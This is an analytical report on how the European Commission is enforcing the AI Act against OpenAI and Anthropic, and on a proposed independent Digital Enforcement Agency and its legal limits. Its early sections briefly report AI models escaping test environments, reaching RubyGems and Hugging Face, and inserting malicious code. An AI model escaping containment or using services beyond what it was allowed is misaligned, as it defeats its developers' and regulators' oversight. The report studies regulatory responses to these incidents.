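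Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" both companies. It was doing so in the everyday sense, but it had not opened formal proceedings, which are a separate legal step. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings and might do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

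In an earlier incident that has drawn less attention, OpenAI models escaped from another test in May and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of software for programmers. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, so the Commission's response to this omission may be a better indication of its willingness to act than its handling of the larger case.

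### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. That exception describes a planned trial with real users better than a closed test from which a model escapes, so both sides can cite the article.

The Commission reads the duties broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this view, a developer that lets a model escape during a test may have failed in its risk assessment even if the model was not yet for sale. Bloomberg's sources said the same about the July incidents.

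Several lawyers disagree or are unsure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are not yet on the market. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers were calling for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use, which suggests they see a gap. Virkkunen has repeatedly said that the Act is sufficient.

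The exemption might protect OpenAI less than it appears to. Sol seems to have been on the market already, since The Next Web mentions that developers had compared it with a Chinese competitor on a coding leaderboard that month. If so, OpenAI could not easily call the test of Sol a pre-release activity, though it could still argue that the version it tested differed from the one it sold.

Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach and the May incident both happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The safety duties already applied, but OpenAI could object to a penalty for what it did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over the companies' conduct since August. As signatories of the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no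 longer acceptable. Even if the July tests were exempt, the AI Office could use its questions about changed practices to help it find out whether the companies had kept that promise for the models they sell in Europe.

Removing a model from the market may not achieve much in such a case. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He thinks regulators should look for powers that would prevent the next incident, and suggests they could restrict internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

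### Criticism from Parliament and outside experts

Brando Benifei, the centre-left MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained of the Hugging Face breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Euractiv reported separately that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act, so his complaint may be truer of Parliament and the public than of the AI Office. Benifei believes the law already gives the Office the powers it needs. He wants the Commission to provide the political backing, money and expertise to use them at once, and wants fines large enough to deter companies.

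Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party, said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-moving events and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He also thought the Commission had neglected AI liability since the start of its term. His criticism is harder to dismiss as party politics than Benifei's, although he has long wanted stricter liability rules.

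On 18 May, the two men and three other members from different political groups had already warned the Commission in a joint letter that the AI Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

In July, before the Commission had its enforcement powers, think tanks, members of Parliament and dozens of AI experts published an open letter urging the AI Office to use them actively, as soon as concerns arose. By that standard the Office was rather slow. It sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the powers, which was quick for August in Brussels, but the formal questions about the two companies' incidents became public only in October.

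In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for more in a second open letter, addressed to the heads of the EU's governments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Their point also applies to enforcement so far, because a request for information relies on the company's own account.

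### Von der Leyen's position in September

Von der Leyen raised the incidents in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, describing AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She warned that more capable models could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale, and promised to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea.

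Her speech did not lead to a proposal for new rules. Asked about Amodei's essay that week, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Later in September, the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because Europe might suffer economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Members of Parliament gave her plans a mixed reception, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

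This hesitation concerns new laws, and anyone proposing a law can reasonably consider the disadvantages to Europe. Those disadvantages would not justify dropping a case against a company that had broken an existing law. But the same 27 commissioners make both kinds of decision, in private. If they conclude in one meeting that Europe can't risk getting ahead of other countries on AI rules, outsiders can't be sure that this won't influence how they decide an AI case in the next.

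Virkkunen took a firmer line in public, saying the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seek an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance. In October she urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

### Signs that the Commission is not lax

The Commission has acted against large American technology companies under its other digital laws. In July, it imposed €890 million in DMA fines on Google despite American threats. It has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, so OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights, among other things. DG CONNECT enforces the DSA too, so the same leadership that promotes AI has placed ChatGPT under a second set of duties. However, designation depends mainly on whether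 a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU, which gives the Commission little discretion to be tough or lenient. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out that the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models, so the designation can't make up for weak enforcement of the AI Act.

The pace under the AI Act is not unusual either. Under the DSA, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, a little under four months after the largest platforms' duties began, and fined the company about two years later. Under the DMA, it opened five investigations the month the main duties took effect. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved more slowly than under the DMA and about as fast as under the DSA.

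### Conflicting goals, few staff or legal caution

One possible cause of the Commission's restraint so far is that its leaders also want the AI industry to grow. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the implementation of the Act, most visibly through the delayed high-risk rules. The same officials also had much else to do in November. While the AI Office was dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission held an AI Innovation Month and a summit on the adoption of AI. The day after the summit, Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, presented his plans to the member countries' representatives on the AI Board. Some of the leadership's attention went to this work, but none of this shows that anybody held back a case.

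A shortage of staff is easier to document. The Next Web put the AI Safety unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September, close to Virkkunen's figure. The unit is supposed to evaluate several companies' most advanced models for four kinds of catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. In late 2024, Voss called for at least 200 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance units.

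Some of the reasons have nothing to do with promoting AI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) describes rigid pay scales, recruitment that takes months and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Advertised salaries were $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. At least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025. But the Commission also decides how to divide its staff between supervision and promotion, so a small safety unit may be both an alternative explanation and a result of conflicting goals.

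A shortage of staff would explain why the Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model. Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now compel access, but it still needs people who can evaluate the models, and an evaluation takes more work than sending questions.

Legal caution fits the Hugging Face case better. The Commission would have to defend a broad reading of the testing exemption, over events that happened before it could impose fines, against companies that can afford the best lawyers. If it lost its first case, the judgment could prevent it from regulating testing for years. A competent independent agency would probably also have collected documents first. It might have done so faster, but four months of enforcement is too short a period to tell.

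On present evidence, caution and a lack of staff can explain nearly all of the Commission's action and inaction on AI models since August. Its conflicting goals are a plausible reason for its hesitation over new laws, and perhaps for the size of the safety unit, but they are not needed to explain why it has imposed no fine. This assessment could change quickly, because the explanations lead to different expectations for 2027.

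| Evidence to look for | Conflicting goals | Too few staff | Legal caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that still publish no training summary | Few penalties, even for obvious breaches | Early penalties, since these cases need no model testing | Early penalties, since the duty is clear |
| A much larger safety unit | Few additional cases | More evaluations, then more cases | More evaluations, but few disputed cases until a court rules |
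| Place where a stalled case stopped | With senior management, a Commissioner or the College | In the units that do the technical work | With the Legal Service |
| Choice of first cases | Developers that matter little to the Commission's other plans | Cases that need little technical work | Released models and conduct after 2 August 2026 |

The training summaries are the most useful of these tests, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. If several of the companies that received letters in August still have no summary a year later and have paid no fine, neither a shortage of engineers nor doubts about the testing exemption will be a good excuse. Records showing where a case stopped would be stronger evidence, but they are internal, and outsiders would probably need a leak or an official inquiry to see them.

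The timing of any proceedings will be harder to interpret. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, and the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact in the hope that a weakened Trump would make agreement more likely. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic were coming. This sequence would fit a Commission that had waited for American pressure to ease, but also one that simply needed until December to read the answers to the questions it sent in the autumn.

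## September 2026: the plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency and whether EU law allows it

On 1 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its powers over AI model developers, Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen published a plan to transfer those powers to a new Digital Enforcement Agency. Zenner works for Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who have criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, but both wrote in a personal capacity. They thank Mariniello, among others, for discussions. Mariniello favours leaving AI enforcement with the Commission for now.

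Zenner and Koomen think earlier reform proposals were either too weak or too open to challenge. Task forces and coordination units fit easily within EU law but cannot make the Commission act. Independent authorities could act, but governments resist them and EU court rulings limit their powers. The plan therefore starts with a cooperation forum, then creates the agency, and leaves EU treaty changes until later.

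### A forum, an agency and a new treaty

The forum would start in 2027 and bring together EU-level bodies for data protection, online platforms, AI, cybersecurity, telecommunications and competition. Its model is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which four regulators plan joint work. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would provide the secretariat. Members could share information and draft joint guidance but not issue binding decisions.

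Zenner and Koomen argue that even a failed forum would be useful, because it would show where the EU needs independent enforcement. If success would make an agency easier to set up and failure would prove the need for one, the forum cannot test whether the agency is a good idea.

Zenner and Koomen propose creating the agency alongside the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. They would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending programmes in health, digital technology, industry and space. As an executive agency, HaDEA works under Commission control and cannot fine companies. The conversion would make it a decentralised agency outside the Commission, with its own legal personality and powers.

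HaDEA has offices in Brussels, a personnel department and an accounting system, and its tasks have changed with each of the last two long-term budgets. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, add that nobody has a stake in keeping it as it is.

Converting HaDEA into the new agency would save less than it seems to. The paper's opening summary says there would be "no new EU agency" and no standalone legislative proposal, but the detailed plan requires a founding law and amendments to the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act and two data laws. HaDEA's programmes would move to other executive agencies, and almost all the new enforcement staff would come from elsewhere, so the new agency would keep mainly HaDEA's premises and administration. The programmes have to move because HaDEA manages digital funding, and an enforcer that kept this work would combine promotion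 and regulation as the Commission does.

The budget timetable is also tighter than Zenner and Koomen suggest. They want the agency to be part of the Commission's budget proposals, but the Commission presented its main proposal in July 2025, more than a year before their paper. Governments and Parliament would now have to add the agency during negotiations. Transferring enforcement to the agency could disrupt cases already under way, as Verfassungsblog warns about the DSA. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, the agency might have to finish them.

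In the long run, Zenner and Koomen want treaty reform that would give cybersecurity, telecommunications and competition their own independent enforcers. All 27 member countries would have to agree, and Zenner and Koomen admit that this requirement "has made treaty revision a thing of the past". The plan for AI therefore depends on what the current treaties allow.

### What the agency could do and what the Commission would keep

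The agency could open investigations on its own initiative or when the Commission or a national authority referred a case. It could request information, carry out inspections, interview people and audit companies. Its executive board would decide whether a company had broken the rules and impose fines and remedies. The College of Commissioners would not vote on any of these decisions.

The Commission would keep its policymaking role and still designate the companies and models that the strictest rules cover. In AI, it would decide which general-purpose models count as systemic-risk models. Zenner and Koomen want this division to protect individual cases from political decisions about the scope of the rules.

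The Commission could still use designation to favour a developer. It could hardly overlook the largest models, which pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. But a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate smaller models because of their capabilities. In those cases, the agency could enforce the safety duties only if the Commission first decided that they applied. Outsiders would at least notice a missing designation more easily than a shelved investigation, since they know which models are on the market.

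The executive board would have a chair and five other full-time members, no two of them from the same country. The Commission would draw up a shortlist, and the Council would appoint the members with Parliament's approval. A Commission representative would attend without a vote. Serving politicians and senior Commission officials could not become chair, and candidates would need at least six years in a related national leadership post.

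Terms would last five years and be renewable once. The chair would lose office early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, which would protect a chair who annoyed the Commission mid-term. But a chair who wanted a second term might need a place on another Commission shortlist, and so might be tempted to please the Commission. A single, longer term would remove that temptation.

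### Deadlines, appeals and fees

Every stage of a case, from opening to final decision, would have a legal deadline. Zenner and Koomen use the 12 to 15 months in the EU's 2025 rules for cross-border data protection cases as a guide. An agency that missed a deadline would have to inform an independent oversight board. If the delay continued, the matter would go to a Board of Appeal, which could set a binding date or refer an unjustified delay to the EU's General Court.

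Such deadlines might prevent regulators from quietly shelving cases, which the present rules for AI models permit. But a deadline for opening a case must run from a specific event, which could be a complaint or a referral from a national authority. A suspicion that arose inside the agency would not trigger the deadline unless staff had to record it.

Companies could challenge a decision before the same Board of Appeal, then the General Court and finally the Court of Justice. At present they go straight to court. The extra stage might settle some disputes early or just add months, and even without it, Google's unsuccessful appeals over its shopping service took more than seven years. Zenner and Koomen hope that a specialised digital chamber of the General Court would save time.

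The agency would get its money from budget lines that the Commission could not cut on its own and from fees on the companies it supervised. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a fee under the DSA, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, as Bruegel notes, so the EU would have to create one. It should not copy the DSA's cap, because a developer without profits would then pay nothing, even if its models were dangerous. A better formula is the one used by AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which bases fees on a bank's size and risk.

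Zenner and Koomen also want outside advisers to disclose their past and present business with supervised companies and to wait before working on a case that affects a former client.

### How many people it would need

Zenner and Koomen estimate that the Digital Enforcement Agency would start with 450 to 500 staff. They base this on AMLA, which expects to employ slightly more than 400 people and directly supervise 40 financial groups, or about ten employees per group. They apply this ratio separately to each of the Digital Enforcement Agency's four fields.

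| Field | Laws | Companies | Staff at ten per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power of the largest platforms | DMA | 7 | 70 |
| Online safety | DSA | 17–18 | 180 |
| General-purpose models and data | AI Act, Data Act, data protection law | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | Parts of the DSA and data protection law | 7–8 | 80 |
| Total | | 20–24 different companies | 470 |

The sum uses the top of each range. The bottom would give 410.

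Most of the companies appear in more than one field, and at least five appear in all four, so each of those five would have 40 supervisors. A staff of 470 for 20 to 24 companies works out to between 20 and 24 people per company, about twice AMLA's ratio. Some duplication is reasonable, because someone who tests a model's hacking skills cannot also judge the terms of an app store, but lawyers and administrators could work across fields. With ten people per company and each company counted once, the agency would need only 200 to 240 people.

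The estimate may be too low for AI. Bruegel expects only half of AMLA's staff to do direct supervision. If the same share applied here, 70 of the 140 people for models and data would supervise companies, or five for each of 14 companies. Some of those 70 would work on cloud services or data protection.

The number of companies is also uncertain. Ten to 14 is a plausible count of the developers of the most advanced models, but in August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright alone. At ten agency employees per company, 30 companies would require 300 employees. Most of these companies would need much less attention than OpenAI, which is a reason to doubt the ratio. The workload depends more on how many powerful models each company releases than on the number of companies.

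Recruitment would be harder still. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 people to move from the Commission, leaving 100 to 150 to recruit elsewhere. But the 350 are planned posts, not current employees, and Zenner and Koomen themselves put the Commission's staffing shortfall in DMA supervision at 76%. Even if the whole AI Safety unit moved, the agency would need almost 100 more people for models and data, and the AI Office's compliance unit could supply only some of them. That field alone could take most of the recruits intended for all four fields.

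Officials on loan from national authorities would also join the supervisory teams, as they do at AMLA. National regulators do not have to lend AMLA anyone, according to ACAMS, although they can do little to stop their staff from applying for jobs there. Few national authorities are likely to employ people who have tested a frontier model, because the AI Act gives that task to the Commission.

AMLA's ratio is itself only a plan. Retail Banker International reports that AMLA's powers of direct supervision start fully in January 2028. In June 2026, AMLA was still explaining the reporting system that will identify which firms are eligible. No one will know for some years whether ten people per group is enough.

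A team of 140 would be a great improvement on the present AI Safety unit, even if some of them worked on data. The Commission could hire that many people without creating an agency, so the staffing estimate supports more funding as much as it supports independence.

### From scrap metal to short selling

The EU treaties do not state which powers an agency may hold. The Court of Justice has set the limits in a series of cases, starting with a dispute about scrap metal.

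In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, imposed a compulsory levy to control scrap prices and left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run it. Two Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, did not pay on time, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to pay. They replied that nobody had properly explained how the bodies had calculated the sums. The Court annulled the orders in 1958.

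The judges allowed an institution to delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion wide enough to make economic policy, because that would transfer the responsibility itself. This rule is known as the Meroni doctrine. *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Patrin, 2021) shows from the case files that the dispute was not originally about delegation, and that the Court raised the balance of powers between institutions on its own initiative. The Court treated this balance as a guarantee for companies, so an AI developer fined by an agency could rely on the doctrine.

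In 1981 the Court added that an administrative body could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Both limits seemed to threaten the powers that the EU gave ESMA, its securities-markets authority, after the financial crisis. In an emergency, ESMA could restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and hope to buy them later at a lower price. The United Kingdom challenged this power in court. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court in the case, recommended annulling the power because he thought it went beyond harmonising the single market, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013).

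The Court disagreed in January 2014. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded it:

- There had to be a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
- National authorities had to have failed to deal with the threat adequately.
- ESMA had to consider whether its measure would work and whether it would do disproportionate harm to the markets.
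- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, inform the national authorities and review the measure at least every three months.

The Commission could also specify the criteria in more detail. The judges concluded that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". They accepted that Article 114, the treaty provision for harmonising the single market, could support decisions addressed to individual companies. Zenner and Koomen want to base their agency on the same article.

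European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) notes that, under the same ruling, the treaty rules on giving regulatory powers to the Commission do not stop Parliament and the Council from giving some to an agency. It also cites the ruling's point that companies can now challenge an agency's acts in court, which removes one of the old reasons for strictly limiting agencies' powers.

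### ESMA, AMLA and the failing banks

ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. AMLA, which the EU established in June 2024, will have similar powers over high-risk financial groups. Bruegel, like Zenner and Koomen, treats AMLA's creation as confirming that EU law allows such agencies. But it is weaker evidence than a court ruling, because it shows only what Parliament and the Council believed they could do, and AMLA has not yet begun the direct supervision that a company might challenge.

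A ruling of 18 June 2024 is less encouraging for the proposed agency. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of Spain's Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the sale plan in less than an hour. The Court held that the technical and discretionary parts of such plans were "inextricably linked", and treated the SRB's decision as preparation for the Commission's. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, finds two models in the case law. ESMA may act alone under precise conditions, whereas the SRB must share its assessment with the Commission, which remains accountable for it.

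In May 2025, an Advocate General examined whether the SRB may decide by itself not to resolve a failing bank, in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV. Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine?* describes the case as helping to clarify when an agency may hold discretionary powers. According to the SRB, the Court's Grand Chamber has since confirmed that the SRB may make this decision by itself. The same agency can evidently be allowed discretion in one decision but not in another.

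Zenner and Koomen are not quite consistent about the risk posed by the Meroni doctrine. In their September article, they object that a European digital agency with the Commission's DSA, DMA and AI Act powers would conflict with the doctrine, but the agency they propose would take over most of the same powers. In the longer paper, they argue that the doctrine does not prevent this as long as the powers are "technically defined, objectively triggered, and fully reviewable". Some of the AI Act's powers fit that description much better than others.

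### Which AI Act powers an agency could hold

Bruegel sees less legal risk in an agency for the AI Act than in one for the DMA. The AI Act is mainly a product law, while the DMA's powers resemble those the treaties give the Commission in competition policy. Bruegel treats designation as discretionary, and investigations, information requests and tests as more technical. The table extends this distinction to the main powers over general-purpose models. Its last two columns are judgements, since no court has considered the question.

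| Power | What the enforcer has to decide | Discretion | Could an agency hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate systemic-risk models | Whether training passed 10^25 operations or, failing that, whether the model is capable enough | Little above the threshold, much below it | In part, but the plan leaves it with the Commission |
| Request information | Which documents bear on a possible breach | Little | Yes |
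| Evaluate a model | Which tests to run and how to interpret them | Some, mostly scientific | Very probably |
| Find that a required document is missing | Whether the developer supplied it | Almost none | Yes |
| Find that a developer has not reduced systemic risk enough | How much remaining risk is acceptable | Great | Doubtful without clearer criteria |
| Order changes to a model or its withdrawal | Whether the gain in safety justifies the loss to users | Great | Doubtful, unless the order is temporary or narrowly defined |
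| Impose a fine | How serious the breach was, within the legal maximum | Some | Probably, if the criteria are clear and the breach is not in dispute |

Bruegel classes identifying infringements as a technical task, but accepts that assessing a company's measures against systemic risk may be subjective. For the AI Act's central safety duty, these are the same decision, because an enforcer cannot find an infringement without first deciding that the developer should have done more.

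Suppose a model breaks into a realistic company network in 30 out of 100 attempts without safeguards, and in two with them. Engineers can check both figures, but testing cannot determine whether two is acceptable. That depends on how many people will use the model, how much it helps defenders find the same weaknesses, and how much risk the public should bear in return. The AI Act does not set a number. If the agency decided that one in 100 was the most it would tolerate and fined the developer, other developers would treat this as the limit, and the agency would in effect have made a rule. Bruegel puts the boundary of the Meroni doctrine at about this point, where decisions set precedents that resemble rulemaking.

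Zenner and Koomen group investigations, fines and remedies together as technical enforcement, but some of these decisions require judgements about acceptable risk, which EU law makes the hardest to delegate. Independence would matter most for those judgements, because a Commission that wanted to spare a developer could easily find a respectable reason. It matters less who handles a case about a missing training summary, which leaves little room for favouritism.

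Supporters of an agency can answer that a "threat to the stability of the financial system" is not a precise test either. The Court accepted ESMA's power because of the conditions attached to it. But ESMA's restrictions were temporary, whereas an order to retrain a model could change a product permanently.

### Ways to narrow the judgement

Parliament and the Council could have the Commission set general criteria for acceptable risk, which the agency would apply to each model. Bruegel proposes a similar division for the DSA, in which the Commission would make the final decision on broad principles and the agency would define technical measures and audit standards. A foreign government could still press the Commission for lax criteria, but it would have to do so in public, and the criteria would apply to all developers. But criteria for AI models could be out of date within months, and a developer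 might design its safeguards to pass the known tests and little else.

The EU could instead copy the SRB's procedure and require the Commission to approve the most far-reaching orders. This would be legally safer, but it would let Washington bargain over enforcement again by demanding that the Commission refuse approval. This arrangement would still improve on present practice if the Commission had only a few days to object and had to publish its reasons. The agency would already have drafted an order, so the Commission could no longer drop the case without anyone knowing.

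For emergencies, ESMA's power to restrict short selling is a closer precedent. An agency could suspend an AI model's distribution after a serious incident if the developer had not contained the danger, and review the suspension every three months. This power would be narrower than a general right to order models off the market, but it would cover the cases where delay does the most harm.

Simoncini would like the Court to change its approach. She argues that technical assessments are never entirely neutral, and that judges should accept an agency's discretion once legislators have set the priorities and made the policy choices. If the Court agreed, it would probably accept an AI agency more readily. For now, she expects companies to exploit the uncertainty by bringing strategic lawsuits against agencies. A new AI agency would therefore be wise to start with clear breaches, such as missing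 documents, before trying to ban a leading model.

Zenner and Koomen acknowledge that their design reduces but does not fully resolve the constitutional tension. Under existing case law, an agency could very probably investigate developers, test their models and punish clear breaches. Its power to decide how safe a frontier model must be could still be challenged until the EU wrote narrower rules or the Court ruled on it.

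### Who would resist

Zenner and Koomen expect opposition from the Commission, which would lose powers and money, and from well-resourced national authorities, which would lose some cross-border cases. They also expect it from technology companies that benefit from fragmented enforcement and from governments that want to limit EU spending. Opposition from the Commission would matter most, because the Commission would have to propose the founding law.

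The Commission already has exclusive power to supervise AI models, so national authorities have little to lose there. They would object to other parts of the plan, especially the agency's right to take over certain cases under data protection law and the Data Act. The agency could take over these cases only after the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had broken down. Zenner and Koomen themselves complain that the Commission avoids confronting governments whose votes it needs, so it might seldom make such a finding. Leaving these cases out would weaken the plan only slightly and remove one source of resistance.

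Governments are also less united against central enforcement than they were. According to Bruegel, ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, though this did not commit them to funding one. Zenner and Koomen propose to limit the cost by using HaDEA's existing structure and transferring staff, which is only partly convincing because they also want at least 100 new recruits.

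Large developers may come to prefer an agency whose decisions do not depend on trade disputes or industrial policy, because those decisions would be more predictable. This could appeal to a company that fears undeserved fines, but an American developer that expects the US government to get cases against it dropped would be worse off.

MLex's *EU needs a new central agency to enforce its digital rules* (2026) summarised the plan on the day it appeared, but mistakenly described the European Data Protection Supervisor as a possible foundation for the agency rather than the forum. Bertuzzi recalled that Brussels and national capitals had opposed similar ideas, but his report carried no comment from the Commission. By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the Council appeared to have taken a public position on the plan. The Commission's next occasion to respond will be its review of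 its digital laws in early 2027, when Zenner and Koomen want it to propose the forum.
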